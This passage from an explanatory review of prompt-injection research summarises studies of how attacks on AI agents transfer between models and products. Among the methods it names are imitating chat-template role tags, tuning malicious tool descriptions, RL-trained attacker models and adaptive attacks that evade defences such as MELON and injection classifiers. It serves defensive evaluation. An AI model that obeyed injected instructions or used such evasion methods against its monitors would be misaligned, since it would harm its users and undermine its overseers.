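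The attack strategy affected success less than the choice of model did. Success rates ranged from 1.6% of attempts for emotional appeals to 4.3% for faking the model's own reasoning, whereas attacks succeeded 17 times as often on the most vulnerable model as on the most robust. Fake reasoning transferred slightly less well in the replays (27%) than the best strategies (around 30%). Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because models write their reasoning in different formats.

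An attack's success can depend on the channel that delivers it, even when the agent's job stays the same. *LivePI* (2026) tested injections through several channels on five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Injections in a group chat succeeded against every model, while those in an email succeeded in only 2% to 20% of cases, so a company that tested its agent only with hostile emails would have missed the group-chat problem. Attacks using links to code repositories succeeded in all four cases on four of the models and in two of four on Opus 4.6. The paper attributes the group-chat result at least partly to the way the agent's software handles chat messages.

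### Near-identical attacks in many scenarios

The simulation-themed attacks from the Arena formed the largest of five clusters of near-identical text. To find the clusters, Dziemian and colleagues turned each successful attack into an embedding, linked any two attacks whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), and kept groups that spanned at least three scenarios.

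| Theme of the cluster | Attacks | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation with its own control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| A formal document announcing new rules | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| A decorated list of high-priority rules | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| An invented ethical "mode" for the model | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless text, such as a job application, that turns into a command | 19 | 3 | 9 |

Each of the first four clusters came from a single contestant, while nine people contributed to the last. These numbers are easy to overread. There are 189 combinations of the 21 scenarios and nine models, so 63 attacks can have succeeded in at most a third of them. The clusters also contain only successes, so the table would look the same if contestants had tried the same template in hundreds of other places and failed.

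The Agent Red Teaming competition has better evidence on whether one attack works across tasks. Its organisers took a template with a slot for the harmful request and counted the scenarios in which it made the agent break its rules. It worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, so an attacker could reuse one template for dozens of goals. However, all of these models were among the weaker ones even in early 2025, and the figures don't cover any of the robust models.

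Injections can succeed much more often when their text is adapted to the user's task. Korgul and colleagues rewrote injections for two tasks to mention what the user had asked for, changing at most a fifth of the words. Successes across the six models rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar task and from 14 to 35 on the food-delivery task. Successes against GPT-5 rose only from one to two out of 35 on the calendar task and stayed at zero on the food-delivery task, so almost all of the gain came from the less robust models. The sample is small.

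### Old emails, newer models and other jobs

The largest public collection of injections comes from a Microsoft-led challenge held from December 2024 to April 2025 and described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant that ran on either Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini. They usually tried to make the assistant send an email containing the word "confirmation" to a particular address. Their emails also had to evade whichever defence was active, such as a classifier trained to spot injections. Participants made 461,640 submissions, about 208,000 of them distinct, and fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded from start to finish.

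The researchers later replayed attacks from the collection on models that had not been part of the challenge.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta's SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

Fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against SecAlign on earlier benchmarks, and at most 0.2% succeeded against GPT-5 on earlier benchmarks for agents. Both did much worse against attacks written by hundreds of people than against a few fixed templates.

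In Abdelnabi and colleagues' study, attacks found on less capable models worked on more capable ones nearly a quarter of the time or more, while in the Arena almost nothing found on other models worked on Opus 4.5. One likely reason is that Opus was the most robust of the Arena's models. Another is that the attackers had different goals. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' study, the goal was to send a one-word email, which looks harmless, and many of the winning texts read like normal office messages, so a model trained to recognise harmful actions has little to detect. The Arena's attacks had to cause clear harm and usually hide it from the user as well. Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that their comparison of models is descriptive, because the models differ in much more than one kind of training.

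They also tested the attacks on other tasks, using GPT-4o each time. In one test they left the attacks unchanged but gave the agent a new system prompt, describing it as a helper for data processing and automation, and put the emails in a data file for it to analyse. The success rate fell from 58% to 37%. This is a fairly small change of task, because the agent still had an email tool and the attacker still wanted the same email sent. When they had a language model rewrite the attacks for new goals, 28% succeeded in making the agent upload a file and 45% in making it delete a calendar event.

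The idea behind an attack can also keep working on newer models after the original text stops working. GPT-5.4 sorted successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families and then wrote 500 new ones from that list. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). GPT-5.4 got no feedback on which attempts had failed, so these rates don't measure how vulnerable the models were to a persistent attacker.

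### Attacks that imitate a message format

Some attacks depend on details that differ from model to model. Each model family has its own chat template, the set of role tags that show who wrote each message. Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *ChatInject*, put imitations of these tags in the data a tool returned, so that an injection looked like a message from the user or developer. The table gives the success rates on InjecAgent, a benchmark of harmful actions and data theft.

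| Target model | Plain text | Its own template | Best template from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2% | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 8.6% | 39.4% | 35.8% (Kimi K2) |
| Kimi K2 | 15.6% | 67.3% | 53.7% (Qwen3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.3% | 40.5% (Gemma 3) |
| Grok-2 | 16.4% | 16.6% | 12.8% (Qwen3) |

GLM-4.5 appears immune to every version of the attack except the one that uses its own markers. It would have ranked among the safest models in a matrix built from attacks on any other model in the table. With Llama 4, even the best markers borrowed from other models lowered the success rate compared with using no markers.

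Attacks transferred better between models with more similar templates. Qwen3 and Kimi K2 have similar markers, and attacks in either model's format worked well on both. On AgentDojo, attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 47.0% of the time with Kimi's template and 19.2% with Grok-2's, which resembles Qwen3's least. Chang and colleagues estimated similarity partly from smaller models in the same families, so their similarity measure is rough.

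Keeping a template secret gave only partial protection. The developers of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't publish theirs, but using Qwen's template raised attack success on InjecAgent from 9.6% to 31.7% for GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% for Gemini. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use templates similar to those of their open relatives. Grok-3 fits this poorly, because the template from Google's Gemma worked far better on it (50.9%) than the one from its own predecessor, Grok-2 (19.7%). On AgentDojo, the templates barely increased attack success against Gemini.

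An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can include the template markers of several model families at once. On the three models tested, this worked better than plain text and gave steadier results than picking one template at random. Removing exact copies of the markers from incoming data isn't a full defence, since markers with a tenth of their characters altered still worked better than plain text. This agrees with Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models judge who wrote a passage partly by its style.

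### Attacks tuned to the surrounding software

An attack can also depend on the product built around the model. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacked coding agents through the description of a malicious tool, which an agent reads before it starts work. The description was meant to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user asked. An attacking model used the agent's system prompt and list of tools to write descriptions likely to work on it, and revised them after each failure.

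Xie and colleagues tuned the descriptions on simulated versions of five products, Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded in an average of 87% of 100 test cases per product. With the same descriptions, the average fell to 50% on the real products. A handwritten attack from earlier work fell from 50% in simulation to 2%. Xie and colleagues attribute the drops to the companies' own defences and to differences between the simulations and the real software.

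Changing only the model inside the simulated agents lowered the attack's success rate more than moving to the real products did. The table shows how often the descriptions tuned on Claude Sonnet 4 worked with each model.

| Simulated product | Claude Sonnet 4 (used for tuning) | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 95% | 95% | 14% | 23% |
| Cursor | 92% | 61% | 52% | 21% |
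| Trae | 89% | 29% | 24% | 2% |
| Copilot | 85% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Windsurf | 73% | 15% | 13% | 34% |

The average over the three new models was 26%, but the results varied widely between applications. Replacing Claude with GPT-5 made no difference on Cline but stopped the attack completely on Copilot. Xie and colleagues think this is because Copilot's prompt puts all the tool descriptions on one unbroken line, and the attack had come to rely on how Claude parsed that line. They didn't test this by changing the layout. A company that switches models may therefore escape an existing attack or remain just as exposed, depending on the application it uses the model in.

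The attack also depended on knowing the agent's instructions. In a version tuned on only two user requests, the average success rate was 70% when the attacking model had the full system prompt and tool list, and 20% when it had neither. Without them, the attack still succeeded against Cline 61% of the time but never against Windsurf. Giving the attacking model related but not identical system prompts, which were publicly available online, raised the average back to 71%. Hiding the current system prompt would therefore do little to protect a product whose older system prompts have already leaked.

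## Can an attacker who practises on weaker models break stronger ones?

Besides replaying old attacks, an attacker can practise on other models first. They can tune a text against a model they run themselves and then send it to the target, or train a language model to write injections and then use it against the target. Tuning a text on one model has done little to make it work better on others. Trained attacker models have broken models far more capable than themselves, but only after practising on a series of targets that got harder in small enough steps.

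### Tuning a text on an open model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, practised on Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights anyone can download. They gave it 20,000 direct injections assembled from an online game and trained a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether an injection would work. Then they altered their starting prompts a word at a time, mostly keeping changes that raised the predicted chance of success. They never queried the other models while tuning the prompts.

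| Model attacked | Success before tuning | Success after tuning on Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (source) | 58.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.2% | 23.2% |

Li and colleagues report that tuning raised the average success rate from 44.6% to 49.6%. Most of that gain came from the model they practised on. On the other four, the average rose from 41.3% to 44.1%, which could be chance, and tuning brought no improvement on GPT-4o mini, the only closed model. When they practised on Llama 3.1 8B instead, success against that same model fell to 36.8%, so the classifier was not a reliable guide even for the model they practised on.

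Tuning helped more on two tasks that the classifier had not seen, raising the average from 20.7% to 36.6%. Li and colleagues had chosen their starting prompts partly for success on one of the original tasks, which probably left less room for improvement on that task.

Their prompts remained readable English. GCG, an older method that uses a model's weights to tune a string of characters, succeeded 58.7% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B, 6.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7% on GPT-4o mini.

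### Learning from near misses

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5B model to write injections. The model writes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to write ones like those that succeeded. An attempt either works or fails, and nearly all early attempts fail, so rewarding only success gives the model little to learn from. The paper's system, AutoInject, therefore also rewards failed attempts that seem promising. A second language model compares each new attempt with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, even when both have failed.

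The comparison helped most against models that were harder to break. On simulated banking tasks, removing it cut the attack success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano.

Chen and colleagues then took texts that had worked on GPT-5-nano and tried them in two other settings. One kept the attacker's goal the same across 16 banking tasks. The other used eight new pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, drawn from all four parts of AgentDojo.

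| Target model | Same goal, 16 banking tasks | Eight new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (source) | not reported | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

The count of five targets includes the source model. The jump from 1.7% to 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how unstable such figures are with so few cases. On that model, a user would probably notice the attack, because the agent finished only 6.7% of its users' tasks, compared with 50.0% without an attack.

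These results also provide little evidence about breaking stronger models. GPT-5-nano is small, but it completed 80.4% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 48.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% for GPT-4.1-nano. The best ready-made template succeeded 1.6% of the time against GPT-5-nano and more than 20% of the time against the other two. For those two targets, at least, the attacks transferred from a more capable and robust model to less capable and robust ones. That direction is also the easier one when researchers replay old attacks.

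### A target that never yields

The September 2026 study by Yin and colleagues tested the harder direction, in which a weaker model attacks stronger ones. Their attacker began as Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and its targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 test cases about shopping, GitHub and daily life, and let the attacker practise only on the GitHub cases. When they trained it directly against either target, it broke 0% of the test cases within ten attempts. A second published training method also scored 0%.

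The reason lies in how this kind of training works. The attacker writes a group of K attempts at the same test case, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all of them fail, every attempt equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. The same happens if all of them succeed. When each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

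1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of ten attempts includes both successes and failures is 99.8% when s is 50%, 9.6% when s is 1%, and zero when s is zero. An attacker that can't succeed even by accident therefore won't improve, however long it trains.

Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same attacker against a sequence of targets, a method called curriculum learning. The table shows the share of test cases broken within ten attempts.

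| Models the attacker practised on, in order | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The final target only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The result depended almost entirely on which models the attacker practised on first. On GPT-4o-mini, it learned to order the agent to drop the user's task. Robust models reject such open contradictions, so this tactic earned the attacker almost no reward against Luna.

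Yin and colleagues also tested why the attacker needed to practise on Luna before Terra. They froze two versions of the attacker and gave each ten attempts at the 180 GitHub cases. The version that had practised only on GPT-5-nano failed against Terra in all 1,800 attempts. The version that had also practised on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts and broke 6.1% of cases within ten. This success rate is low, but about one in every sixteen groups of ten attempts contained a success to learn from, which was enough for further training to improve the attacker.

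Practising on an easy target therefore helps only if the attacker can then sometimes beat the next, harder one. A developer whose model withstands every attack from an untrained attacker has learned little about how it would hold up against someone who has practised on a series of intermediate models, and anyone can buy access to most of those.

### Where the trained attacker carried over

Yin and colleagues then tested the finished attacker, without further training, on seven models it had never practised on. The table shows its success within ten attempts. The middle columns separate the GitHub cases, which the attacker had practised against other models, from the rest.

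| Target model | GitHub cases | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 94.4% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with SecOPD, a defence against injection | 80.0% | 90.5% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0% | 31.8% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 46.7% | 30.5% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.9% | 12.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.6% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16.7% | 2.9% | 7.3% |

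Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 0% on five of the first six models and 0.2% on Muse Spark, so essentially all of its later success comes from practice. Part of the transfer depends on familiar tasks, and against GPT-6-Luna the attacker did two and a half times as well on cases it had practised as on those it had not. A real attacker who knows which tasks an agent usually performs can practise on them too, so the higher figure may be more relevant for a widely used product. The attacker also broke 29.9% of cases against Terra on AgentDojo, a benchmark it had never practised on.

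Sol resisted best, but the 7.3% is a weak guide to how it would fare against an attacker trained on Sol itself. On the GitHub cases, the frozen attacker succeeded in 7.9% of single attempts against Sol, about four times the rate that had been enough to start training against Terra. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train the attacker against Sol because it costs much more to query.

Further practice on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3, which it described as more resistant to injection. The attacker tuned on 1.2 still broke 73.9% of cases on 1.3, without practising on it. An attacker that had practised on neither version broke 22.0%, down from 35.5% on 1.2. Meta's improvement therefore looks real against an attacker that has practised on neither version, but much weaker against one that has practised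 on the previous release.

### The gap between attacker and target

An untrained 4B model failed against Terra, as Panfilov and colleagues would predict. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 open models as attackers after fine-tuning away their refusals. In each pair, the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and in most methods it revised its prompts based on the target's answers.

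The attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their MMLU-Pro scores. Against the targets, success declined slowly as a target's score approached that of the best attacker (about 62%) and quickly once it passed that point. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and define

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

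For the median target,

logit(attack success) ≈ 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

An attacker scoring 62% would succeed about 60% of the time against a target scoring 45%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 5% against one scoring 85%. A few early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavy safety training.

The study measured jailbreaks, so its equation doesn't support forecasts about injection. A jailbreak request is a warning sign that more capable models recognise better. An injected request to forward a file may look ordinary, and the agent has to work out who is asking. Chen and colleagues add that a jailbreak needs only general compliance, whereas an injection needs a particular tool call with every detail correct. GCG, which came from jailbreak research, succeeded in 23.0% of their injection tests on Qwen3-4B, compared with 42.5% for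 AutoInject. The injection competitions and *INFUSE* also found only weak links between a target's capability and its resistance, with no sharp drop in attack success at the attacker's own capability level.

The result for attackers is more likely to carry over, since a more capable model has a better idea of what might persuade another one, but a general benchmark doesn't measure what an attacker gains from practice. Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 45.0% on Terra after training aimed at writing injections, not at general knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their framework might not capture a weak model trained into a strong attacker, but added that the trained attackers of the time often did poorly on newer targets. The results on Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6-Luna show that this reassurance no longer holds.

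### GPT-Red

Large developers can start from a much better attacker. By late 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to search for attacks on its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Its later system, GPT-Red, began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, July 2026). Training GPT-Red used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind a production GPT-5 model.

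OpenAI trained the attacker and defenders together. The attacker could change one tool result or a few unimportant files, try its text on a defender, read the response and revise. It was rewarded when its final attack worked, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker faced gradually harder opponents.

An attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on one narrow kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders. When they tried the attacks that an early version of the attacker had found against each of nine models on the other eight, the attacks often failed. This suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weak points. Its generality differs from that of a universal text, because the attacker's method carries over between models even though the texts it produces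 may not.

In a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. The comparison favours GPT-Red, which could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had a single attack and could not test drafts, and considerably better when it could. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

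A trial on a working product was closer to what an outside attacker faces. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent that takes requests over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, then attacked the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an item's price to $0.50, getting the agent to order an expensive new product and sell it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

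OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on whole categories of task that it never saw in training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test set, and up to 89% in the best case. In the Arena copy, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time, and that Sol's general capability and its tendency to refuse harmless requests did not change.

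These figures describe resistance to OpenAI's own attacker. Yin and colleagues, using a 4B model and public access, broke 93.8% of their cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra, both from the same GPT-5.6 release. Sol resisted their attacks much better, but it was also the one they couldn't afford to practise on. Their tasks also differed from OpenAI's, so the results don't contradict each other. But they show that training a model against a very strong attacker can leave it open to a much weaker one that learned elsewhere.

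### A larger haul can train a weaker defence

One explanation for such openings is that an attacker can find thousands of successful injections that mostly use the same trick. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *PIPETTE*. They ran two published attack trainers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on AgentDyn and collected every injection that worked. They then retrained each model on each collection, by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate recordings of correct behaviour.

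On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.8% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.4% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that were in neither collection. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. The last column is for the researchers' own attack trainer.

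| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows. Only the first row shows a large gap, and the others differ by one or two tasks, so the safest reading is that the extra attacks brought no clear benefit. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against the original Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harsher than normal use.

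To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, and condensed the descriptions into a list of techniques. A second model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for ChatInject's attacks, which were not in any of the collections. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving early in training and sometimes fell. Both tools include a bonus for variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attacker could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

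PIPETTE gives a bonus when a working injection uses a technique that isn't on its list yet. Its list reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. It also collected the most injections, 8,299, and trained the best defence in all four rows, so a large collection does no harm in itself. Variety probably explains the improvement, but the three tools also sample attacks differently, and nobody has checked the model that grades variety against human judgement.

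The imitation rows look better than they are because the model also completed fewer ordinary tasks after imitation training. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before retraining, 15.5% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's collection, and 29.9% after imitation training on PIPETTE's. Part of its low hijack count after training on RL-Hammer's collection probably reflects an agent that had stopped doing much at all. The model kept its original level, at 41.2%, only when He and colleagues replaced imitation with their own training method, which scores individual words and tool calls according to whether they serve the user or the attacker.

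## Does a low attack success rate mean that an agent is secure?

A company choosing a model for an agent usually starts from a published attack success rate, which measures one collection of attacks on one set-up, often the model by itself. Once the agent is running, attackers can choose new attacks, and the agent works inside a product with its own safeguards and permissions. Either difference can change the rate by a factor of ten or more.

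### Attacks built for the target

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to suit a particular target and its defences. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 blog post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares adaptive attacks with ready-made ones against an AgentDojo agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, which the attackers had not used to develop them.

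Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five attacker goals, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have broken practically every case, so some cases must be nearly immune. The average doesn't reflect how much harm each goal would do. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked and would be serious. Stealing and deleting the user's files worked less often, but even a low success rate is worrying when one success would do so much harm.

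Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended model and used the best to produce the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop injection, and the table shows how eight of those ten did against automated attacks.

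| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the input with delimiters and tells the model which to heed | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Fine-tunes the model against injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for injections | above 90% |
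| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. The attack on MELON shows how an attacker adapts. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the same data. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the data as containing an instruction. An attacking model given this design wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising.

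To get these rates, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether anyone could break the defences, not how much effort it would take. Against the classifiers, the attacker also received the classifier's confidence score after each try, which an outsider would rarely get. The researchers still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

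Other attack methods have produced similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. Human attackers may do better than automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded in every case.

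### One message or a conversation

An attacker who can type to a model can spread an attack over several messages and react to each reply. Conley and Chang (2026), in the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and with longer conversations, which contained 6,986 attacks in all. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
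|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were equally vulnerable to single-prompt attacks, but in conversations Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. A buyer who relied on the single-prompt test would have missed this difference.

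The extra messages can't explain all of this. An attacker with the same starting prompt and more turns should do at least as well, apart from chance, yet all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations. The two tests must therefore differ in what they asked for or how they counted success. Single-prompt rates are calculated per prompt and conversation rates per attack, and the average conversation contained almost five attacks.

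Most of the study also concerns jailbreaks. The attack mechanisms it lists are two kinds of direct injection and three kinds of jailbreak, with no indirect injection, and many of the prompts sought content such as hate speech or profanity. Conley and Chang tested the models outside any product. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, described the conversations as "multi-turn prompt injection attacks", so a reader could mistake 88.3% for the chance that a hostile web page hijacks a Grok agent. The study's one result on extraction is that 41% of 75 attempts to obtain a model's prompt over a conversation succeeded. Each model faced about five of these attempts.

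### The model with its safeguards

The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. Anthropic's July 2026 browser test for Claude Opus 5 used professional red-teamers' attacks in 129 simulated environments kept out of training. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment. Anthropic tested each model first on its own and then with "auto mode", which adds two layers of protection that an attack must get past. Probes inspect whatever a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. The table shows results with thinking on.

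| Model | Attempts that succeeded, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The models' attack success rates differ by a factor of more than 30 without safeguards, but are nearly the same with auto mode. A company comparing the models alone would have ruled out Mythos 5, although the product tested, Claude Cowork, always runs with some safeguards. People who use Cowork without auto mode still have the probes, so their risk presumably lies between the two sets of results.

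The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also looks smaller when measured by scenario than by attempt. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 12 against Sonnet 5, but those against Opus 5 were concentrated in a few scenarios where the same attack kept working.

Safeguards helped less in other settings. In the coding test, adding probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts. Probes barely changed the rate for Mythos 5, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11 of 40, probably by chance. When Opus 4.8 controlled a screen, probes cut the rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%. VentureBeat reported that in a similar setting, attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

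The version of the safeguards also matters. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the rates were 12.0%, 11.1% and 2.4%. Attacks succeeded about a third as often on Haiku with the improved safeguards as on Opus with the old ones. A developer can make an agent considerably more or less secure without changing its model, and a score for the model alone would not reflect that.

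### What zero successes can show

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero in the browser test, noting that it holds only with auto mode on. How much does zero out of 129 prove? If such attacks would break a share p of scenarios in the long run, the chance of seeing no success in 129 independent scenarios is (1 − p)^129. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

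(1 − p)^129 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

The 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios broken within ten attempts is about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give about 0.23%, but the ten attempts in each scenario aren't independent. To show with the same confidence that attackers break fewer than one scenario in 1,000, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack. Even a rate of one in 1,000 could matter for a popular agent, which would have about a 63% chance of being hijacked at least once over 1,000 such scenarios.

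The bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker doesn't pick attacks at random from the same pool, and can revise an attack until it works. The system card gives no sign that the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode. Such revision broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. In other ways, the test may overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests give attackers many attempts and let them practise on the test scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt.

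In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent ran code from a downloaded file without noticing. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Instead, the attacker had arranged the files so that an ordinary-looking command did something harmful. An injection benchmark would not have tested for this attack, and the 2.3% bound doesn't apply to it, but it could do the same damage to the computer's owner.

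### Injections on live web pages

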